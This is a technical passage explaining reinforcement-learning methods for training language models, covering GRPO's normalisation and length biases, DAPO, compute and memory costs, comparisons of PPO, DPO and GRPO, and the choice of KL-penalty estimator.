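The division by σ changes how much each prompt counts. For rewards of 1 and 0, Bay and Yearick show that the update from a group with both right and wrong responses, before clipping and the KL penalty, is

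$$g = \sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-)$$

where $\bar s_+$ is the average direction in which to move the parameters to make the correct responses more likely, and $\bar s_-$ is the same for the wrong ones. (This leaves out the division by length.) Without the division by σ, the multiplier is σ² instead:

| Correct responses out of 8 | Multiplier with the division | Multiplier without it |
|---|---|---|
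| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

With the division, a group with one correct response has 66% of the weight of an evenly split group, compared with 44% without it. GRPO therefore gives relatively more weight to prompts that the policy nearly always fails or nearly always solves.

Yao and colleagues identify the objective that this weighting implies. Let p be the policy's success rate on a prompt. The plain policy gradient increases p. For a large group, σ is close to √(p(1 − p)), and dividing the gradient by it gives

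$$\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla_\theta\big[\,2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\,\big]$$

GRPO thus maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p, where p is a prompt's success rate, instead of average accuracy. Raising p from 1% to 2% adds 0.083 to that prompt's term, and so does raising it from 98% to 99%. Raising it from 50% to 51% adds only 0.020.

Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right", 2025) drops the division, which makes accuracy the objective again. The reweighting may not be a defect, though, because progress on very hard problems may be worth more to a developer than the same progress on moderately hard ones. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, with 6,000 prompts that each had one adjustable success rate, GRPO improved the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) also defends the division. The division also gives extra weight to prompts that the policy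 has nearly mastered, which is harder to justify.

The formula also overstates the effect for small groups. At G = 8, a prompt with a 5% success rate usually produces eight wrong responses and therefore no update. Bay and Yearick calculate that its expected update is only 54% of what a very large group would give.

### Dividing by length

GRPO also averages over the tokens of each response before averaging over responses. In the group with two correct answers, each token of a wrong 100-token response gets a weight of −0.58/100, or −0.0058. In a wrong 1,000-token response, each token gets a tenth of that weight. GRPO therefore penalises each token less in a long wrong response than in a short one, and rewards each token less in a long correct response. The policy gradient does not divide by length, because the log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities.

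Dr. GRPO divides by a constant instead of the response's length. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, adds up the terms for all tokens in the group and divides by the group's total number of tokens. Every token in a group then counts equally, although in the published formula a token still counts for less in a group of long responses than in a group of short ones. DAPO's developers noticed that very long responses often contained gibberish and repetition. The original averaging barely penalised these, and under it response length and the randomness of the policy's choices grew in ways the developers considered unhealthy.

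### Groups that waste samples

A group of G responses contains both right and wrong answers with probability

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

At G = 8, the chance that a group contains both right and wrong responses is 99% for a prompt with a 50% success rate but only 34% at 5% or 95%. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured success rates, and found that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous. The wording of the prompt can also decide whether training is possible. Yi Hou (2026) found in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* that a 1-billion-parameter base model got 0.08% of GSM8K responses right with no worked examples in the prompt and 18.3% with three. The share of groups carrying any signal would be about 0.6% (40 of 6,400) at the lower success rate, compared with about 80% at the higher one.

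DAPO addresses this with dynamic sampling, which discards unanimous groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones. The discarded groups would have contributed nothing, so the average direction of the update doesn't change, but each update now averages over a larger number of informative groups.

DAPO's developers added their changes one at a time to GRPO on Qwen2.5-32B and measured accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems:

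| Training | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| + ignore responses cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| + higher upper clipping limit | 38 |
| + gradual penalty for approaching the length limit | 41 |
| + equal weight for every token | 42 |
| + dynamic sampling | 50 |

DAPO raises the upper clipping limit from the usual 1.2 to 1.28, and leaves the lower one at 0.8, to help unlikely tokens gain probability. With a limit of 1.2, training stops pushing up a token that starts at 1% once it reaches 1.2%, whereas a token that starts at 90% can rise to 100% without being clipped.

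Dynamic sampling made the largest difference and equal token weights the smallest, although the developers say equal weights also made training more stable. The table only shows each change added on top of the previous ones, so the gain from each may depend on the order.

Dynamic sampling needs more responses per update, as *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) notes. The DAPO paper argues that the longest responses usually determine generation time anyway, and reports that its run with dynamic sampling reached the same accuracy sooner. *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026) reports that an adaptive version of the sampling improved training efficiency by 52.91% over ordinary DAPO.

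Mixed groups also give biased advantage estimates on very hard and very easy prompts. A mixed group of eight has at least one correct response, so its average is at least 0.125, even if the policy's true success rate is 1%. Before any division by σ, the correct response gets an advantage of at most 0.875 instead of 0.99. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that mixed groups underestimate the advantage of correct responses on hard prompts and overestimate it on easy ones, and that dividing by σ doesn't remove the bias. This is less serious than the title suggests, because RLOO's average over all groups, with unanimous ones counted as zero, is still unbiased.

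### Correct answers that the group misses

A mixed group can also lack some kinds of correct answer. The earlier policy answers "17:25" half the time, "5:25 pm" 10% of the time and the wrong answer, "17:15", 40% of the time. The chance that a group contains both right and wrong answers but no "5:25 pm" is 40% for two responses, 57% for four, 43% for eight and 3% for 32. In such a group, the update directly reinforces "17:25" but not "5:25 pm", which can lose probability.

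*F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) derives this pattern in general. Very small groups often produce no update, and very large ones include the rare answers, so medium-sized groups are the most likely to produce an update that leaves those answers out. In the paper's experiments, GRPO had higher pass@1 but lower pass@256 with groups of eight than with groups of two. This may be one cause of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed after RLVR.

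Their remedy multiplies every advantage in a group by $(1 - k/G)^\gamma$, where k is the number of correct responses among the group's G responses and γ sets the strength. At γ = 1 with groups of eight, the multiplier is 1/4 when six responses are correct and 3/4 when two are. This counteracts GRPO's extra emphasis on nearly solved prompts and mostly preserves its emphasis on hard ones. With Qwen2.5-7B and groups of eight, it raised average pass@256 in mathematics from 64.1 to 70.3 for GRPO and from 69.3 to 72.5 for DAPO, without extra samples.

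### One reward for every token

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, based on the verifier's score for the final answer. If a response correctly reaches 16:35 as an intermediate step and then wrongly answers 17:15, the correct step gets the same advantage of −0.58 as the wrong digit.

Comparing many responses partly corrects this. Suppose all eight responses have the same length and begin with the same words about 16:35. The two correct responses raise the probability of those words with a total weight of 2 × 1.73, and the six wrong ones lower it with a total weight of 6 × 0.58. These weights cancel, so the probability of the shared step doesn't change. The digits of "17:15" appear only in wrong responses, so their probability falls. But long pieces of reasoning rarely share exact wording, and a good step that appears in only one wrong response becomes less likely.

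Ahmadian and colleagues' results suggest that finer credit isn't always necessary. They varied λ, which controls how much PPO relies on the value model's predictions for unfinished responses, and found that reward was highest at λ = 1, where PPO relies on them least. But they worked with summaries and chat replies, which are much shorter than the reasoning that verifiers are now used to train.

Researchers have tried several ways to give tokens different credit:

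- *DeepSeekMath*'s developers also trained with a reward model that scores each reasoning step. A token's advantage is then the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that end at or after it, so a late mistake still counts against earlier tokens but an early mistake doesn't count against later ones.
- *Beyond Binary* (2026) rewards code for passing some of its tests at each turn of a task. Using the raw pass rate lowered the score on CodeElo, a competitive programming benchmark, from GRPO's 31.6 to 29.4. Adjusting the reward for the difficulty and density of the tests raised it to 37.6.
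- *Learning from Own Solutions* (2026) weights tokens with the help of a correct solution that the policy itself has written. This worked for groups with at least two correct responses. Including groups with only one made the policy's outputs collapse into very little variety.
- Yao and colleagues charge each token for the drift from the reference policy that follows it, as well as its own. This redistributes the KL penalty and leaves the verifier's reward as it was.

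Partial rewards can make training worse when they measure progress badly. A final verdict is crude, but it is at least about what the developer wants.

### Which parts of the loss matter?

Two studies from 2026 removed parts of GRPO to test the effect. Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), in *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, trained three small instruction-following models on 1,800 GSM8K problems, with eight responses to each problem. The table gives the models' accuracy on the GSM8K test set.

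| Training | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 61.1% | 37.9% |
| GRPO | 50.9% | 71.0% | 43.0% |
| GRPO without the ratio and clipping | 53.1% | 72.7% | 43.3% |
| GRPO with only positive advantages | 35.6% | 70.6% | 41.3% |
| Raw reward, without a group baseline or clipping | 44.7% | 63.6% | 41.1% |

The group baseline helped all three models. Removing the ratio and clipping did no harm here, although on two Chinese benchmarks it lowered the Llama model's average from 30.1% to 26.6%. Ignoring the wrong responses left the smallest model worse than before training, but lowered the other two models' scores by less than two points.

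Yi Hou's experiments help explain the result for clipping. One comparison reused each batch for 32 consecutive updates, so the data was far out of date by the end. With GRPO's clipping, accuracy on held-out GSM8K problems was 53.8% and 52.1% in two runs, about the same as the 52.6% from fresher data. With the ratio but no clipping, it was 48.0% and 46.3%. Clipping therefore seems to matter when developers reuse a batch many times and to make little difference otherwise. Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average in their runs, where the policy changed slowly between batches.

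The choice of normalisation made little difference. Hou compared four variants, including Dr. GRPO and one that reinforces only above-average responses. Their averages over two runs ranged from 49.7% to 53.7%, while two runs of the same variant differed by up to 1.8 points. Dr. GRPO scored higher than ordinary GRPO in both runs (52.9% and 54.4% against 52.6%), but the lead is no larger than the variation between runs. *Beyond Binary* also found only a small advantage from replacing the division by σ with a fixed constant.

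These tests used models with at most 1.5 billion parameters and short answers. In Hou's main run, the average response grew only from about 107 tokens to between 126 and 136, so a bias toward long wrong answers could have little effect. DAPO's developers allowed up to 20,480 tokens, so their experience is better evidence of how the length term behaves in training for long reasoning.

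## How do the methods compare in cost and stability?

Compared with PPO, DPO mainly saves time by avoiding sampling, while GRPO mainly saves memory by avoiding the value model. Published comparisons of how well the methods work depend heavily on data and tuning.

### Memory for a 7-billion-parameter model

In a common setup, training takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter. The parameter and its gradient take 2 bytes each, and the other 12 hold a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages for the optimiser. A frozen parameter takes 2 bytes. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore needs 112 GB during training and 14 GB when frozen.

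| Method | Models in training | Frozen models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | policy | none | 112 GB |
| DPO | policy | reference | 126 GB |
| GRPO with a verifier | policy | reference | 126 GB |
| PPO with a reward model | policy, value model | reference, reward model | 252 GB |

DPO trains on a fixed set of responses, so a developer can compute their log-probabilities under the reference model before training and store them. The reference model then doesn't have to stay in memory, which reduces DPO's memory use to 112 GB. GRPO trains on new responses at every step, so it needs the reference model throughout training and reaches 112 GB only if the developer drops the KL penalty. On GPUs with 80 GB each, PPO needs at least four to hold its models, while the other methods need two.

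These totals leave out the intermediate results that training stores to calculate gradients, any extra copies of the policy used for sampling, and the cache that a model builds up as it generates text. For Llama 3.1 8B, the cache for one response of 14,000 tokens takes about 1.8 GB, so generating 16 such responses at once takes 29 GB, twice the memory of a frozen 7B model.

LoRA can shrink the memory totals by freezing the original weights and training small matrices added to them, so that only the added parameters take up 16 bytes each.

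### Time

SFT and DPO train on finished responses, whose tokens a network can process in parallel. PPO and GRPO have to generate the responses first. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a 10,000-token response takes about 10,000 sequential passes through the network. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) derives the computational requirements of each method and finds that PPO's are the highest. GRPO avoids the value model's computation but has the same generation bottleneck. DPO generates no responses during training, so its computational requirements are much closer to those of SFT.

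DPO still takes longer than SFT. If a forward pass is one unit of work, a backward pass, which calculates gradients, is about two, so SFT needs three units per response. DPO needs three units for each of two responses, plus a forward pass for each under the reference model, or eight units per pair. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) estimates that three passes over its data with LoRA take 11.0 hours for SFT and 32.6 hours for DPO on one H100 GPU. That ratio of 3.0 is close to the 2.7 from this rough count.

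Generating responses can take far more hardware than updating the policy. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with 80 GPUs, using 64 to generate responses and 16 to update the policy. They also compared two ways of coordinating the two groups. In one, the first group generates a large batch and the second then makes several updates from it, which leaves hardware idle. In the other, the first group generates continuously and receives new parameters after every update. Both methods reached similar final accuracy, but continuous generation used much less computation to reach it.

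Removing the value model doesn't save time if the method that replaces it needs more samples. In *REBEL*, Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024) measured the time and memory several methods used on models with 2.8 billion parameters. Their method, REBEL, samples two responses per prompt and trains the policy so that changes in their log-probabilities match the difference in their rewards. DPO and plain REINFORCE used less time and memory than REBEL. PPO used more of both, and so did RLOO with four responses per prompt, although RLOO has no value model.

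Agent tasks add the time it takes to run the environment. If each attempt runs 50 commands that take 2 seconds each, a batch of 768 attempts needs about 21 hours of machine time for the commands alone. Running the attempts in parallel shortens the wait but requires hundreds of separate environments.

### The cost of the signal

Online training needs far more judgements than people could provide directly. Khatri and colleagues' standard batch had 768 responses, so 1,000 updates required 768,000 judgements. These would take a person 12,800 hours at one minute each. A verifier or a trained reward model can score the responses without this labour.

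A verifier that takes little compute to run can still take a lot of work to build, because developers may have to repair or discard many tasks before training, as they did for TMAX. If checking an answer requires another language model, the check also uses memory and generation time.

Developers can avoid much of the cost by reusing other people's work. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 6,000 demonstrations from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then ran GRPO on about 7,500 prompts with a public reward model. The resulting model averaged 42.1 on seven benchmarks, mostly of chat and writing. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had trained on more than 25 million examples, averaged 30.8. Meta's model was still better at general knowledge and at following precise instructions. The comparison leaves out the cost of creating Gemini and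 the reward model.

### Predicting the return on more computation

Reinforcement learning now uses enough computation that developers can't test every variant at full scale. By Khatri and colleagues' account, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version of R1 trained without SFT, took 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, or 3.75% of the computation used for pretraining. (A GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour.) Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on finding out whether short runs can predict the results of long ones. They measured accuracy on 1,000 held-out mathematics problems and fitted the curve

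$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here C is the computation spent and $R_0$ is the starting accuracy. A is the ceiling that accuracy approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation needed for half the total gain, and B controls how steeply accuracy rises.

Suppose two recipes both start at 30% accuracy and have B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 52% and makes half its gain by 500 GPU-hours. The second has a ceiling of 61% but needs 2,000 GPU-hours to make half its gain. After 1,000 hours the first recipe leads by 45% to 40%, so a developer who stopped there would choose it, even though it would trail by 51% to 58% after 16,000 hours.

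Khatri and colleagues started from a method similar to GRPO, with no KL penalty, and varied one choice at a time. Numerical precision had one of the largest effects. The programs that generate responses and those that train the policy do arithmetic slightly differently, so they can assign different probabilities to the same token, which distorts the probability ratio in the loss. Using higher precision in the final layer raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Three ways of normalising advantages gave similar results, as did sampling between 8 and 32 responses per prompt with the total batch size fixed.

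They combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then removed one component at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. The ceilings barely changed, and most of the differences were in efficiency. Even the precision fix made little difference to the 8B model once the other components were in place, so its large effect depended on the weaker recipe they had tested it with.

Short tests can also miss instability. The starting recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of responses were reaching the length limit. ScaleRL remained stable for 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first 50,000 closely predicted the rest. That curve had an accuracy ceiling of 0.645, while a power law, the usual choice for pretraining, implausibly predicted 100% accuracy.

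This method is useful for comparing recipes, but Khatri and colleagues mostly used it to predict performance at twice the computation, and at most nearly three times. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the plateau usually appears only late in training, which most runs with limited computation do not reach. It finds that extrapolating to about twice the computation is highly reliable in mathematics but less so in coding and planning. The ceiling also applies to only one model and one set of training data. Khatri and colleagues' larger Llama-4 Scout model surpassed the 8B model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning computation.

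### Head-to-head comparisons

Early comparisons favoured PPO over DPO. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) found PPO ahead on both dialogue and competitive programming. They attributed much of PPO's success to large batches, normalised advantages and a reference policy that slowly follows the trained one. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) found smaller gaps, with PPO ahead by up to 2.5 points in mathematics and 1.2 in general tasks. Better preference data improved instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8 points. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared online and offline training more broadly and found that online training did better. Neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data fully explained this advantage, and larger policies didn't remove it.

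Gao and colleagues' experiments help separate the effect of new samples from the effect of the loss. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. The table gives win rates averaged over three runs.

| Training | 1.4B model | 2.8B model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 24.9% | 28.2% |
| DPO | 42.7% | 53.7% |
| Iterative DPO | 47.2% | 63.1% |
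| PPO | 51.7% | 67.4% |
| REBEL | 55.1% | 70.2% |

Iterative DPO, which trains on new responses, closed half the gap between DPO and PPO for the smaller model and about two-thirds for the larger one. These fractions are approximate because DPO also trained on different prompts from the other methods. REBEL's lead deserves some caution because Gao and colleagues were testing their own method. REBEL's win rate with a 6.9-billion-parameter model was 78.1%, practically the same as the 77.9% for RLOO and 77.6% for PPO that they took from other papers.

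Bhaskar and colleagues compared DPO, PPO and GRPO on chat, with the same reward model for all three. They trained the models to write out their reasoning before answering, but scored only the final response. These are averages over the seven benchmarks:

| Starting model | Before | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, after SFT | 31.2 | 36.3 | 39.0 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after SFT | 33.0 | 37.4 | 39.3 | 40.2 |
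| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, after SFT | 37.8 | 43.0 | 48.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, after SFT | 34.1 | 37.9 | 42.2 | 43.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no SFT | 1.4 | 4.3 | 25.6 | 28.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no SFT | 10.6 | 22.9 | 10.0 | 36.4 |

After SFT, GRPO leads PPO by 0.4 to 3.1 points and DPO by 2.8 to 6.0. In matching runs without written reasoning, PPO was slightly ahead of GRPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (45.5 vs. 45.1). The differences are much larger without SFT. PPO gained nothing when it started from the Qwen base model but did well from the Llama one, so it does not always fail without SFT.

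The gaps are also small in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, which trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. On GSM8K, the model scored 48.4% before training, 50.3% after PPO, 50.8% after GRPO and 53.3% after DAPO without dynamic sampling. The test has 1,319 problems, so each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and the 0.5-point difference between PPO and GRPO could easily be chance.

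In the same study, dynamic sampling added more than 25% to the time per step without improving accuracy. DAPO's developers had found it the most valuable of their changes, but they trained a model about 20 times as large on much harder problems, so neither result shows whether dynamic sampling is worth the extra time in other settings.

### How much comes from data and tuning?

Bhaskar and colleagues changed more than the loss in their DPO runs. They sampled the response pairs once, from the initial model, so DPO never trained on the updated policy's responses. They also used a different software library for DPO and, in some cases, a lower learning rate. The gap between DPO and GRPO therefore includes the effect of fresh samples and possibly of tuning.

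Their other experiments show that the choice of reward model and prompts also matters. With GRPO on Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the reward model with the weaker ArmoRM lowered the average score from 42.1 to 30.2, a drop about twice the gap between GRPO and DPO. Replacing the chat prompts with a random sample from the Tülu 3 collection lowered the average from 42.1 to 37.1, slightly below PPO's score with the original prompts.

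Test settings can matter just as much. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* tested one small reasoning model on 500 mathematics problems with different limits on response length. The model's score rose from 52.2% with a limit of 2,500 tokens to 73.4% with a limit of 16,000, without further training.

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compares 51 algorithms on Qwen 2.5 models, holding everything except the loss constant, and reports that some rankings reverse as model size changes. Results at 1.5 billion parameters may therefore not predict which algorithms work best at 70 billion.

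Comparing methods under identical settings can be unfair, because a learning rate that works well for one loss may work badly for another. *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) uses the same settings for models from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, which it says may not be optimal for every size. It also gives both methods a similar number of training examples, but GRPO generates several new responses to each prompt, so the amount of computation can still differ.

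The advantage of training on new responses looks real, since it appears across several tasks and research groups. The evidence that GRPO learns better than PPO is much weaker. GRPO's lower memory use is a stronger reason to choose it when a verifier is available and no good value model exists.

### Using the methods together

The methods need different signals and tend to fail in different ways:

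| Method | Signal | Models in memory | Sampling during training | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | demonstrations | policy | none | copies the flaws and narrow range of its data |
| DPO | comparisons | policy, usually a reference | none | makes chosen responses less likely and drifts outside its data |
| PPO with a reward model | comparisons, through the reward model | policy, value model, reference, reward model | new responses for each batch | becomes unstable, often because of a poor value model |
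| GRPO with a verifier | automatic checks | policy, sometimes a reference | several responses per prompt | learns nothing from unanimous groups and loses variety |

Developers often use several of these methods in sequence. *WildTrace* (2026) describes modern post-training as typically involving SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Tülu 3 used them in that order, with PPO and a verifier in the last stage.

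Running the stages that need less compute first can make the compute-heavy GRPO stage more efficient. Suppose a model solves a problem in 5% of attempts. Only 34% of groups of eight will contain both right and wrong responses, so GRPO has to generate about 24 responses for each useful group. If SFT raises the success rate to 30%, 94% of groups are useful and the average falls to between eight and nine responses.

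Combining different rewards is harder. Bhaskar and colleagues started from the same SFT model and ran GRPO for 120 updates on chat prompts, mathematics prompts, or batches that alternated between the two. AlpacaEval 2 is a chat benchmark, and MATH-500 is a set of difficult mathematics problems.

| Training prompts | AlpacaEval 2 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 29.7% | 18.8% |
| Chat | 52.3% | 19.4% |
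| Mathematics | 28.5% | 24.7% |
| Alternating | 39.0% | 24.0% |

Alternating kept most of the gain in mathematics but less than half of the gain on AlpacaEval 2. Each subject received only half as many updates, so a longer run might recover more.

Training on one subject after another has its own problems. Bhaskar and colleagues also gave their chat training to OpenThinker2-7B, which already specialised in mathematical reasoning. Its average on four chat and writing benchmarks rose from 37.4 to 40.5, while the same method brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 48.3. Distilling separate specialists into one model, as in the Kimi K3 and Nemotron 3 Ultra recipes, avoids the need to choose an order, but developers have to pay for a training run for each specialist.

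## Does training against a verifier still need a KL penalty?

Many developers who train against verifiers have dropped the KL penalty, and their models still learn to reason. A penalty can still stabilise training on out-of-date samples. How well it works depends on how the training program estimates the divergence and whether it puts the estimate in the reward or the loss.

### Arguments on both sides

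*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) reports that DAPO's developers removed the KL penalty to let the policy explore further from its starting point and to reduce memory use. Without the penalty, training also no longer has to run every response through a frozen reference model.

The exploration argument gets stronger as responses get longer. If the policy's log-probability exceeds the reference's by an average of 0.05 per token, the log-ratio adds up to 1 over 20 tokens and 100 over 2,000. At β = 0.04, subtracting the penalty from the reward lowers the reward by 0.04 for the short response and by 4 for the long one, while a correct answer earns only 1. GRPO avoids this growth because it averages the penalty over a response's tokens.

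A third argument is that the policy has less to exploit. Lambert says verifiable rewards are much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models, though this assumes the verifier is sound. When β is small, the optimal policy under the KL penalty already produces responses the verifier accepts almost every time, so removing the penalty hardly changes the target.

However, a verifier that checks only the final answer does not measure anything else about the response, including whether the reasoning stays in one language, or how training affects the model's other abilities. Shah and colleagues list language drift and forgetting among the problems that the penalty is meant to reduce. A run can also become unstable and collapse long before it gets near the optimum, so only experiments can show whether the penalty prevents this.

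### What published recipes did

DeepSeek-R1's developers kept GRPO's version of the KL penalty, as Shah and colleagues report. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ProRL's developers also kept a penalty but periodically reset the reference model. According to Lambert, GLM-5's developers removed the penalty to speed up improvement, and the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference policy.

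| Recipe | Year | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 2024 | yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | yes, in the loss |
| ProRL | 2025 | yes, in the loss, with reference resets |
| DAPO | 2025 | none |
| ScaleRL | 2025 | none |
| GLM-5 | 2026 | none |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | none |
| TMax | 2026 | none |

The recipes differ in many other ways, so the trend is weak evidence about the penalty itself, but it shows that developers can train strong models without one. Removing the penalty doesn't necessarily lead to runaway drift, either. In a GRPO run on OLMo-2-7B with β = 0 that Lambert calls healthy, the reward climbed over about a million responses while the divergence from the starting model rose and then fluctuated.

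A reset replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy, returning the measured divergence to zero. As in iterative DPO, the penalty then limits drift within each stage. If the policy starts with a 20% success rate and β is 0.5, the KL-optimal policy succeeds 65% of the time. If training reaches that optimum and the developer resets the reference, the next optimum succeeds 93% of the time, and the one after another reset succeeds 99% of the time. Liu and colleagues say ProRL's resets solved the performance problem that led others to drop the penalty. But a reset also makes any damage permanent, because a policy that has lost some ability becomes the new reference.

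### Two estimators of the same divergence

A program can estimate the KL divergence from sampled responses in more than one way. Let u be the reference's probability for a sampled token divided by the policy's. The two common estimators are

$$k_1 = -\log u, \qquad k_3 = u - 1 - \log u$$

The first is the log-ratio from the definition of KL divergence. The second adds u − 1, which averages to zero over the policy's samples, so both estimators have the same average. For the earlier policy that shows its working 90% of the time, with an evenly split reference, they give:

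| Response | Share of samples | u | k1 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the working | 90% | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Bare time | 10% | 5 | −1.61 | 2.39 |
| Average | | 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Unlike k1, k3 is never negative, and it is much less noisy when the two models are close. If the policy shows its working 55% of the time, the true divergence is 0.005, and a single sample has a standard deviation of 0.10 for k1 and 0.0007 for k3. If it shows its working 90% of the time, the standard deviations are about equal, at 0.66 and 0.67. Liu and colleagues warn that k3 can have infinite variance when the distributions differ greatly.

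### Why the reward and the loss are different places

An accurate estimate of the divergence can still give the wrong update. When the parameters change, the average of an estimator k changes for two reasons. The value of k for each response changes, and so does the frequency of each response:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[k] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\nabla_\theta k] + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[k\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)]$$

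Putting the estimator in the loss, as in GRPO, means differentiating k itself, which gives only the first term. Subtracting it from the reward, as in PPO-based RLHF, means treating k as a constant, which gives only the second term. Neither term is guaranteed to equal the full gradient.

In the two-response example, suppose a single parameter sets the log-odds of showing the working. The true gradient of the KL divergence is positive, at 0.20, so reducing the penalty means lowering those odds back toward an even split. The next table shows the average gradient for each combination and how Shah and colleagues' training runs behaved.

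| Estimator and place | Gradient in the example | Behaviour in training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | 0.20 | stable |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | unstable in several runs |
| k3 in the reward | −0.20 | partial or complete collapse |
| k3 in the loss | 0.40 | stable |

Putting k1 in the reward gives the correct gradient because the missing first term averages to zero. If k1 is in the loss instead, only that first term remains, so its gradient doesn't depend on the reference policy and adds only noise.

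With k3 in the reward, the gradient in this example has the wrong sign. The penalty is 2.39 for a bare time but only 0.14 for a response with working, because the bare time has become rare. Subtracting these penalties from the reward makes the bare time rarer still. Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse to the high bias and variance of using k3 in the reward, and this example shows one form the bias can take.

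With k3 in the loss, the average gradient is the gradient of the KL divergence in the other direction, from reference to policy, calculated separately for each next token. GRPO's penalty therefore doesn't optimise the objective it was derived from, although it still moves the policy toward the reference.

Liu and colleagues show how differently this version treats large changes. Each sampled token gets a weight that says how strongly to push its probability down, or up if the weight is negative. The correct weight is −log u, while k3 in the loss gives 1 − u:

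| Change in a token's probability | Correct weight | Weight from k3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% → 2% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1% → 50% | 3.9 | 0.98 |
| 50% → 1% | −3.9 | −49 |

The k3 weight never exceeds 1, however common the token becomes, so it only weakly opposes text that the policy has started to overproduce. When the policy samples a token that it has nearly stopped producing, the weight becomes very large.

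Liu and colleagues recommend either k1 in the reward or a third estimator, $k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log u)^2$, in the loss. In the example, k2 averages 0.29, which underestimates the divergence of 0.37, but its gradient is exactly 0.20. ProRL used k2 in the loss. The proof treats a whole response as one action. If a program instead computes k2 for each token and sums the results, the gradient omits an early token's effect on later drift.

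These results all assume that the current policy generated the responses. If an earlier version of the policy generated them, every combination in the table gives a biased gradient unless the program reweights the samples. Liu and colleagues point out that programs that put the penalty in the loss commonly omit this reweighting.

### What the choice is worth in practice

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics with RLOO, at values of β from 0.05 to 1. Subtracting k3 from the reward led to collapse at every β. They then compared the two stable versions, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss, on two mathematics tests and on college-level physics, chemistry and biology questions, subjects the training data did not cover. The table shows the average relative improvement of k1 in the reward over k3 in the loss.

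| Model | Mathematics | College science |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (β = 0.05) | 6% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 16% | 4% |

These gains are measured against another kind of penalty, not against training without one. Smaller values of β generally gave better results with both kinds. When Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to predict the inputs and outputs of short programs, the run with no penalty did best.

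k1 may also do better partly because its penalty is effectively weaker. In the two-response example, k3 in the loss gives a penalty twice as strong as k1 in the reward at the same β. If weaker penalties work better, a comparison at equal β favours k1. Shah and colleagues tested several values of β, but tuning it separately for each version would make the comparison fairer. They also tried putting the estimator in both the reward and the loss, which restores the full gradient. Both k1 and k3 then performed better than k3 in the loss alone, which supports their view that the bias itself does some harm.

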